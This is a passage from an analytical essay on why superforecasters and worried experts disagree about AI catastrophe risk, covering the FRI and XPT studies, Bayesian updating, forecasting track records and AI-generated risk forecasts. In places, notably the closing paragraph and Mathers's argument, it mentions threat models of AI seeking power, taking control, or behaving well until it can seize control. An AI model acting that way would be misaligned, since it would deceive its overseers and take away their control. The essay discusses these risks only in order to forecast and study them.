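Both groups use long arguments, so Teshi's account suggests that they don't differ simply in whether they trust such arguments. Both also use historical comparisons. The concerned group, for example, pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

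One EA Forum commenter argued that nobody can call this a difference in worldview without knowing whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If its members do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the difference follows from the positions themselves, since people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while skeptics can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Rosenberg and colleagues want to study whether the same split appears in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately.

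The two groups' different attitudes to theory showed most clearly in a question about alignment. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would find a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would put the existential risk at 2%, while the median skeptic would not change their estimate. But a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted, so the skeptics' answer may reflect doubts about the panel as much as doubts about theory.

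## Whether unpersuaded forecasters are evidence against the argument

After a median of 80 hours of work, the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration were almost exactly as skeptical as before. Someone who finds the case for AI risk convincing could conclude that the skeptics had missed something, or that the case is weaker than it looks. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the XPT but not on the collaboration, argued for the second conclusion in March 2024, in a long exchange under the institute's post announcing the results.

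### What Mathers claims

Mathers argues that long, complicated arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, so anyone who accepts the argument for high AI risk needs a good reason to treat it as an exception. If careful people with no obvious stake in the matter spend many hours on the argument and still find it weak, it probably isn't good enough to be an exception. Almost any view has some smart and well-informed supporters, so Mathers would become really confident in an argument only if it persuaded such people chosen roughly at random. He does not claim that the skeptics' figure of about 1 in 1,000 is right, and he admits that the case for trusting it is not very strong, because superforecasters mostly answer quite different kinds of questions.

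Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts in the skeptical group, suggested that worried people argue at length because they predict a break with the past. Nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone. Very deadly technologies have never been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has ever been able to run without people. Mathers agreed, but he didn't think this helped the worried side. A debate judge might give extra credit for defending a difficult position well, but people who want true beliefs should usually avoid such positions.

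Mathers linked his caution to academic philosophy, where many arguments have plausible premises and convince the people who make them, yet never bring the field to agreement. LessWrong users take arguments just as seriously but have reached a consensus on some large questions, and he wondered whether this had made them too optimistic about what argument can achieve. The consensus might only mean that people with similar personalities use the site.

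He conceded that his rule is less reliable when an argument depends on scientific or mathematical knowledge that the outsiders lack, and he was open to being told that AI risk is such a case. He also conceded that he was more worried by a much simpler argument, that if people create agents more powerful than themselves, those agents could end up in charge. He based this argument loosely on the history of colonialism, but noted that the comparison is weak because people get to design the new agents. Doubts about the longer argument don't affect this one much.

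Mathers also doesn't think low estimates make work on AI risk a waste of money. He thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would justify spending a small share of the world's income on prevention, which is far more than anyone spends now. Some of the skeptics agreed. One thought a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### How FRI chose the skeptics

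Alex Lawsen, who had taken part in the collaboration, objected that FRI had picked these superforecasters because they gave AI catastrophe a low probability, so failing to persuade them was very different from failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. He also pointed out that they earned their reputations on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records at least as good. He did expect the skeptics to do slightly better as a group on ordinary questions over the next two years.

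Mathers accepted that he had overstated his case but replied that the XPT had already tested a much less selected group, and its superforecasters hadn't moved toward the experts either. People then complained that the participants had spent too little time on AI and had met the wrong experts. FRI gave some of the more skeptical participants more time and different experts, and they still didn't move. Mathers thought the less skeptical superforecasters would probably have reacted the same way.

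Lawsen's objection is right, but the selection was less strict than it sounds. FRI required an estimate below 1% for extinction by 2100, and the median XPT superforecaster gave 0.38%, so at least half of them would have qualified. The skeptics FRI chose started the collaboration at 0.10%, much closer to that median than to the concerned group's 25%.

A different kind of selection weakens Mathers's reply more. FRI recruited the skeptics from among people who had already been through the XPT's debate and still gave less than 1%, which excluded anyone the XPT's experts had persuaded to go higher. The collaboration was therefore partly a second test of people who had already heard the arguments and not been persuaded, so it adds less to the first test than a new group would have.

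Sanders still thought the result was informative, because the skeptics could have started low and then moved up by a few percentage points as they found holes in their earlier thinking. Mathers said he would have drawn a different conclusion if the superforecasters had all risen to 1% or 2%, still far below the concerned group's estimates.

### Whether superforecasters beat experts

When the XPT's results came out in July 2023, EA Forum users had a similar argument about Tetlock's research and the superforecasters' low estimates. One commenter wrote that Tetlock had shown superforecasters to be much better than experts at prediction, so everyone should revise their views on AI. Another replied that the research had compared individual experts with the averaged answers of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential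 risk forecasting tournament?* reports that simply taking the median of the XPT participants' answers improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts.

The best-known evidence for the superforecasters is a claim that they beat US intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by about 30%. technicalities and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, traced it to a study of the Good Judgment Project and found that it doesn't support the claim. (Yagudin is one of Samotsvety's founders.) The study compared two things:

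- The project's most accurate formula for pooling forecasts. It gave more weight to people with better records and then pushed the combined answer closer to 0% or 100%.
- A prediction market in which intelligence analysts bet against one another. It seems to have had little trading, which makes a market less accurate.

When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 30% therefore seems to come from the formula. The researchers also identified the best formula only after seeing how every formula had performed, although they reported that several others came within 2% of it.

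The study didn't test superforecasters separately either. A commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the winning formula drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment later confirmed that no pool had consisted only of superforecasters. Good Judgment also acknowledges in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

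This doesn't show that experts are better. Another commenter noted that the analysts could answer questions on any subject, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. technicalities and Yagudin found only one study, unpublished, that compared a pool of forecasters with a pool of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. They thought there was a 40% chance that expertise matters more in complex subjects such as machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the XPT's superforecasters and experts were roughly equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

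So nobody can settle the disagreement about AI by saying that superforecasters generally beat experts. But Mathers's argument depends only on superforecasters being careful enough to recognize a good argument after spending a long time on it.

### Politics, software and chess

Whether forecasters would recognize a good argument for AI doom depends partly on what kind of question AI risk is. A participant in the July 2023 discussions argued that it is partly geopolitical. On this view, a rogue AI would have to win some kind of struggle against humanity before it could kill everyone, and AI researchers are experts in software, not in war, weapons or how governments respond to threats. The participant would trust a leading researcher's claims about the next language model, but not about an AI that builds unstoppable tiny machines within a month.

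Another commenter argued that generalists do worse on subjects like AI. Most people have followed politics all their lives and understand it passably well, and political events usually have precedents that forecasters can count. AI is more technical, and the systems in question don't exist yet.

In a later discussion on LessWrong, one commenter placed forecasting questions on a spectrum from geopolitics to chess. Choosing the best chess move is also a prediction, but nobody would ask a superforecaster instead of a grandmaster to do it. Most people also wouldn't expect superforecasters to judge a grant application better than an experienced grantmaker. The commenter didn't know where long-range questions about AI belong on this spectrum.

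The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him most about whether failures would grow into a permanent loss of control. That depends largely on how governments and companies react to disasters, and generalists who follow politics may well have an advantage in predicting those reactions. The advantage shrinks if the AI is so capable that the human response hardly matters, and judging whether it will be that capable is closer to the chess end of the line.

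### Who gains from a high estimate

Some people attributed the gap to motives. One commenter in the July 2023 discussion said AI safety workers have a giant financial and status incentive to exaggerate, since their jobs depend on the risk being high. Mathers argued more subtly that the worried people, if right, are among the most important people in history, and that stories about salvation and damnation have always given people a sense of meaning. A superforecaster, by contrast, loses very little by deciding that the risk is 2% instead of 0.1%.

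Others found the charge of self-interest unconvincing. One replied that AI safety wouldn't make a list of the thousand best careers for someone who wanted to be rich and famous. Another pointed out that AI developers profit from playing the risk down, so self-interest would explain low estimates of the risk just as well. The charge would also apply equally to people who study nuclear war or climate change.

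Selection can also skew the estimates of both groups. Worried people are more likely to go into AI safety, but a good forecaster who puts the risk above 1% may also leave forecasting to work on AI, which lowers the average estimate among the remaining forecasters.

Some evidence suggests that the XPT's experts had a stake in the subject. About 44% of them reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. But the XPT's reciprocal scoring gave superforecasters a reason to keep their estimates close to those of other superforecasters. Neither fact shows how far off the estimates are. Mathers is probably right that worried people have more at stake personally, but that is a reason to check their arguments with outsiders, and the dispute is about what to conclude from that check.

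### How far to move

Scott Alexander had the same problem with the XPT, which he discussed in a post also available as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He thinks it is sometimes reasonable to disagree with experts because they don't understand statistics or prediction, but he couldn't say that of superforecasters. He had another reason to disagree with them, which was that many participants had probably not met the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb those arguments in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics.

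Alexander also considered a compromise in which people act on the outside view but keep a separate record of what they would believe from the arguments alone. The record prevents double counting. If ten friends all adopt their group's average and report it, an outsider may mistake their agreement for ten independent judgments. He joked that the superforecasters and the experts had each refused to move toward the other, so both groups seemed to endorse not moving.

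Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25% chance and, for simplicity, believes it will happen if and only if the argument for it is sound. The odds that the argument is sound are then 1 to 3. This person learns that a group of careful forecasters has studied the argument and rejected it. If the forecasters were twice as likely to reject a bad argument as a sound one, the odds fall to 1 to 6 under Bayes's rule, or about 14%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely to reject a bad one, the odds fall to 1 to 3.6, or about 22%.

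The table assumes that the forecasters would have a 90% chance of rejecting a bad argument.

| Chance that they would also reject a sound argument | Ratio | The 25% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.2 | 22% |
| 45% | 2 | 14% |
| 18% | 5 | 6% |
| 3% | 30 | 1% |

Mathers and Lawsen disagree about the first column. Lawsen thinks that forecasters whom FRI chose for their skepticism, and whose experience is in short-term politics, might easily have rejected a sound argument too. Mathers thinks this is less likely. Neither gave a number, but even a ratio of 5, which would be a large concession to Mathers, only lowers a 25% estimate to about 6%. Lowering it to the skeptics' own 0.12% would take a ratio of about 280. The forecasters would then have to be people who almost never reject a sound argument, and nobody in these discussions believed they were that reliable.

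The update is smaller still if the person has other reasons to worry, such as Mathers's simple one. Suppose someone gives the long argument a 30% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 60% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which again makes the overall risk 25%. With a ratio of 2, the chance that the argument is sound falls to about 18% and the overall risk to about 19%, rather than 14%. Anyone who had already accounted for the disagreement of most skilled forecasters should update even less. Carlsmith gave this as one reason for his own small update.

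The rule also applies to skeptics. The concerned group, too, spent weeks on the other side's arguments and mostly kept its view. If that result is twice as likely when the skeptics are wrong, a skeptic at 1% should go up to about 2%. The same ratio moves a worried person by 11 percentage points and a skeptic by one, so people can treat the evidence the same way and still end up far apart.

### Evidence, ignorance or the wrong expertise

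About two dozen people took a position on the unpersuaded forecasters in discussions on the EA Forum, LessWrong and Alexander's blog from 2023 onward. They gave three kinds of reply, and a few people gave more than one.

| Reply | Roughly how many people gave it | What it implies about the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasters have the wrong kind of expertise | 10 | Close to 1 |
| Their low estimates or resistance are real evidence | 8 | Well above 1 |
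| They don't understand the argument | 7 | Close to 1 |

The most common complaint was about expertise. Lawsen's version was about short-term politics. A LessWrong user thought that a good record should count only on the subject where someone earned it, and that superforecasters' record on AI was poor. Vasco Grilo thought the XPT's superforecasters had overestimated the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of about 600,000, so he saw little reason to trust them on AI. If he is right, their AI estimates could also be much too high. Lack of expertise makes a forecast less informative, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is too high or too low.

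People who attributed forecasters' skepticism to a lack of understanding had some direct evidence. A former Metaculus employee had often asked professional forecasters about AI risk and found that many knew almost nothing about the arguments and had no interest in them. That may be true of forecasters in general, but it doesn't describe the collaboration's skeptics well, since each group could name most of the other's main arguments. When the commenter MaxRa suspected that the skeptics hadn't thought deeply enough, titotal replied that the skeptics had put in 80 hours. Titotal had spent hundreds of hours on the subject and thought the skeptics' points were good.

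MaxRa's other reason was that the skeptics' arguments seemed unconvincing. This reasoning can become circular, because a worried person who treats every rejection of the argument as a failure to understand it has set the ratio at 1 in advance. A LessWrong commenter made this objection to people who dismiss superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI, since the two sides disagree partly about how to reason about AI. The reply was that correct arguments are a good reason to defer to someone, and everyone has to judge for themselves whether the arguments are correct. Both points are fair, and people can check their own judgment by asking whether they would have accepted the same forecasters as good judges if the forecasters had agreed with them.

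A commenter called ramekin suggested that the groups differ in personality, an explanation that fits none of the three kinds. People who are more anxious, or more open to strange ideas, may find the end of the world more believable, and eight weeks of discussion won't change their temperament. FRI noticed that the skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience, but nobody gave the participants a personality test. If ramekin is right, neither the skeptics' resistance nor the concerned group's acceptance is much evidence about whether the argument is sound.

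Researchers could estimate the ratio by collecting technical disputes that events have since settled, giving the original arguments to skilled forecasters who don't know the outcomes, and counting how often they reject the sound arguments and how often they reject the unsound ones. None of the people arguing about the skeptics cited such a study, so each had to guess how often a careful outsider rejects a good argument.

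## How the forecasters' AI predictions have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's shorter-range questions had answers, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the price of hydrogen, and four of them were about AI capabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and domain experts had assigned 24.6%. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off.

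### Four results, perhaps one surprise

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

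If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The results would then favor the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But all four came from language models, which improved much faster than people expected in 2022, and that one fact probably explains most of what happened. Counted as a single surprise, the results favor the experts by a factor of about three.

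The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and for AI that expectation happened to be right.

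Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and educated members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Applied to AI, the trend rule predicts increasingly capable systems and no catastrophe, which is roughly what many superforecasters believe. But it can't predict when growing capabilities would cause a catastrophe for the first time.

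FRI also compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of various long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. So neither skeptics nor worried people can claim that the tournament's more accurate forecasters were more likely to share their view. But the test was short and most of it was unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show whether the people who foresaw AI's progress were also more worried about AI.

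### What an underestimate of AI changes

Many superforecasters gave low estimates of the risk of AI doom partly because they regarded the AI progress of 2022 as hype. That view has turned out to be wrong. How much they should raise their estimates depends on how much of their optimism came from expecting AI to be weak.

The answers from Good Judgment's superforecasters allow a rough check. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and their answers implied a 2.4% risk. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by then, and nothing else changed, the implied risk would rise to 6%, still far below Samotsvety's 38%.

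AI that arrives sooner might well change other things too, because it leaves less time to prepare. Estimates of biological risk suggest that AI capabilities can matter a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. Someone who wrongly expected AI to stay below those levels would therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of five, even with sound views about everything else.

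But the superforecasters expected humanity to survive mainly because of their views on whether an AI system would seek power, whether it could kill people in remote places, and how governments would respond to a disaster. None of the 38 questions tested those views, and an Olympiad medal doesn't show whether they were right.

There is a little evidence so far about how society responds to AI. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A skeptic could point out that the government acted before any catastrophe, and a worried person could reply that it acted after Anthropic had released the models. Very capable AI systems have so far had no large effect on total output or employment, much as the superforecasters expected. This fits their view that society absorbs new technology gradually, but the same thing would happen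 in the early years if the worried were right.

### Who was too slow in 2025 and 2026

More recent predictions have gone wrong in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected the least progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well by listening to them.

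He included his own mistakes, some of them from a forecasting panel he had joined.

| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
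| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem of the Millennium Prize kind | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026, a few months before AI solved one, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of it happening that year. He calls AI progress a forecasting anomaly, because methods that work well on other subjects keep failing on it, though he notes that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

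One explanation for Todd's errors is that in early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it guarantees a fairly large error whichever trend holds. He also thinks he misread the benchmarks. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

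Any such list can mislead, because forecasts that are too slow get refuted first. Suppose a forecaster names 2030 as the most likely year for each of ten milestones, and they arrive one a year from 2026 to 2035. That is a good set of forecasts, since about as many milestones come early as late. But anyone who checks at the end of 2027 will find that two milestones have come early and none has come late, so the forecaster will seem to have been too slow every time. Someone who predicted 2028 for all ten will look better at that point, but much worse by 2035.

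Todd wrote in October about several forecasts for the end of December, so some of this applies to him. AI had already passed the forecasts that were too low, but those that looked too high still had two months to come true. One of these is his own guess of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue, which he suspects was too optimistic. Company leaders also benefit from the timing, because their boldest claims are mostly about future years. Todd also chose which forecasts to revisit and did not score them all by the same rule.

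I don't think this explains away the pattern. AI solved one problem 28 years before the 2054 date researchers expected, which is hard to attribute to when the forecasts were checked. The XPT's climate questions and the forecast about work tasks had fixed dates, so forecasters could have erred in either direction. But the timing of the check does mean that the evidence that "almost everyone was too slow" is stronger for mathematics, programming and revenue in 2025 and 2026 than for AI's path over the next few decades.

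One of the more accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose writers include Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the more worried people in this debate. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion. This record is a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo and Lifland about how quickly AI will improve. But their estimates of the chance of AI takeover also depend on how hard it is to control a system more capable than its developers, which revenue doesn't measure.

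### Superforecasters change their minds about AI's importance

Superforecasters have noticed that AI is improving faster than they expected. The best record of how their views have changed is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched publicly in November 2025. LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from industry. In an early survey, the experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040.

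In LEAP surveys in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026, respondents predicted how important AI would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's ten-point scale for technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed about half of the gap between the groups. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely rose from 7 (credit cards) in 2025 to 8 (electricity) in 2026.

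On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier year for AGI, 2047 instead of 2050. Even these forecasts may still be too slow. In the same survey, superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete with that reliability would be ones that take a person 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a test of Anthropic's Mythos model had already put the figure at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

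The AGI dates call for caution because LEAP asked when most of its own panelists would agree that AGI exists, so the answers combine forecasts about AI with forecasts about the panel's future judgment. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread an earlier question of this type, about how fast AI would progress. FRI corrected its description of that question but maintained that its main findings stood. titotal wanted LEAP to ask directly how likely each kind of progress was, and to ask separately about anything it needed for scoring.

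Even with higher expectations for AI progress, about 70% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville has changed his mind about what AI can do, though he gives no probability of doom. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville 2026). He had doubted that such models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but their solutions to open mathematical problems convinced him that they could. He had also come to think that hard-to-explain human judgment matters less in forecasting than he once believed, because people often use it as a substitute for analysis they don't have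 time to do. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the subject, but he was also admitting a mistake in public.

### Estimates of catastrophe in 2026

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe. As in the XPT, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's probabilities. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and the others from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

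| Assumption about AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (overall estimate) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's 5% is less than half the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 for almost the same event, even though AI has progressed faster than people expected in the four years since. LEAP's figure for rapid progress, 10%, is also lower. This adds to the suspicion that the XPT's AI experts were unusually worried. LEAP's panel is a different and broader group, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

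These estimates also show how an error about capabilities affects an estimate of risk. FRI describes rapid progress as multiplying the risk by about five, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the factor for 2030 is more than twelve. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the slow and rapid scenarios are possible. If someone who shares the median expert's view of the risk in each scenario raises their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50%, their risk estimate for 2100 rises from 2.8% to 6%. So even a large change of mind about how fast AI is improving only about doubles the estimate.

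In these posts FRI gives only the experts' medians for a catastrophe of this size, so they don't show whether superforecasters have moved from the 2.13% they gave in 2022. For a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, superforecasters gave a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%. A forecaster can therefore give a low estimate of doom and still expect serious accidents. Superforecasters seem to expect that AI will do real damage but that people will stop it from spreading, as Good Judgment's reviewers did when they assumed a trillion-dollar failure.

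LEAP's participants disagreed about this step as well. Some thought warning events would lead governments to impose protective rules long before a tenth of humanity was at risk. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds.

Another survey published in June 2026 produced much higher probabilities than the 0.3%, but mostly for different outcomes. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on 272 experts, who considered 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), they judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion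 in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, whereas LEAP's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The $100 billion threshold is close to the one for LEAP's smaller disaster, which LEAP's experts also thought fairly likely, though over a much longer period.

People who lead work on AI safety gave far higher numbers in 2026. In February, the organizers of an invitation-only meeting of leaders and thinkers in existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, even though the definition required AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs, including physical ones.

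Part of the gap between 25% and the LEAP experts' 5% reflects a difference in the outcomes being forecast, since people can lose control of their future without dying. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely. Several readers of the results pointed out that selection also matters. One complained that the guests came largely from a single cluster of opinion and had received reading that promoted some of its priorities.

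Among the 59, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but timelines explained only about 6% of the variation in those estimates (a correlation of −0.25). If the same holds more widely, superforecasters could adopt the safety leaders' timelines and still disagree with them about doom.

### When AI makes the forecasts

In July 2026, several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. AI systems also held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament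 that August.

This was sooner than forecasters had expected. In a LEAP survey published in February, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the human standard by 2028, and the median expert predicted by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Five months later, AI had matched that standard, though not beaten it. Some of the superforecasters who expected an early win thought it would mean little, since many of the questions are about data-rich subjects such as weather, sports and finance.

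Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, made a stronger complaint after the result. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which are more accurate. FRI acknowledges that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round for fall 2026.

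FRI has already begun to use AI for the question that superforecasters and experts couldn't settle. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of risk forecasts made by four leading models. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says that the process runs every week. The first forecasts were higher than those of LEAP's experts:

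| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | LEAP's median expert, May–June 2026 | AIRO, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

Even if these models forecast as well as superforecasters, their 12.3% may not be a good reason to reject the superforecasters' 2.13% for the same date. Both are known for forecasting ordinary questions well, and there are specific reasons to doubt that this skill carries over.

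Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and a model can do well on these by staying close to the market price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. Dominus examined 527 entrants, including the median of the human superforecasters, and found none that clearly beat the price it received, after allowing for the number of entrants. Forecasters can't rely on market prices in the same way for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because people have little reason to bet on an event that might leave them unable to collect.

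Forecasts about AI often answer conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster is if AI reaches a certain level. When FRI tested models on such questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them. AIRO relies on conditional questions for part of its output. Each model estimated how capable the best AI would be in six months, then assumed a result at the high end of its own range. This assumption raised the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42 overall, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. FRI is looking for ways to check this kind of reasoning, including a computer strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with one thing changed.

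Human and AI forecasters have also both done worst on questions about AI progress. Shortly before AI solved a Millennium Problem, one AI model put the chance of that at 5%, so its forecasts about AI in 2050 may not be reliable.

The four models' forecasts are also not independent, because two of the models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four can read the same human forecasts online, including LEAP's and the XPT's. Even so, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median was 6% in September, but Harford (2026) put it below 5% in an October column, *The problem with P(doom)*. A weekly forecast should respond to news, but a change of that size within weeks in the probability of something decades away suggests that the estimate is not very firm.

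AIRO may eventually produce a record that people can check, because it also covers smaller harms, such as AI-related incidents that add up to 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses and might learn something from them about larger ones. Smaller losses would be a good guide if catastrophes are the rare extremes of a steady run of accidents, as they are with epidemics. But the accident record would give little warning of the danger that worries Carlsmith, a capable system that behaves well until it can take control.
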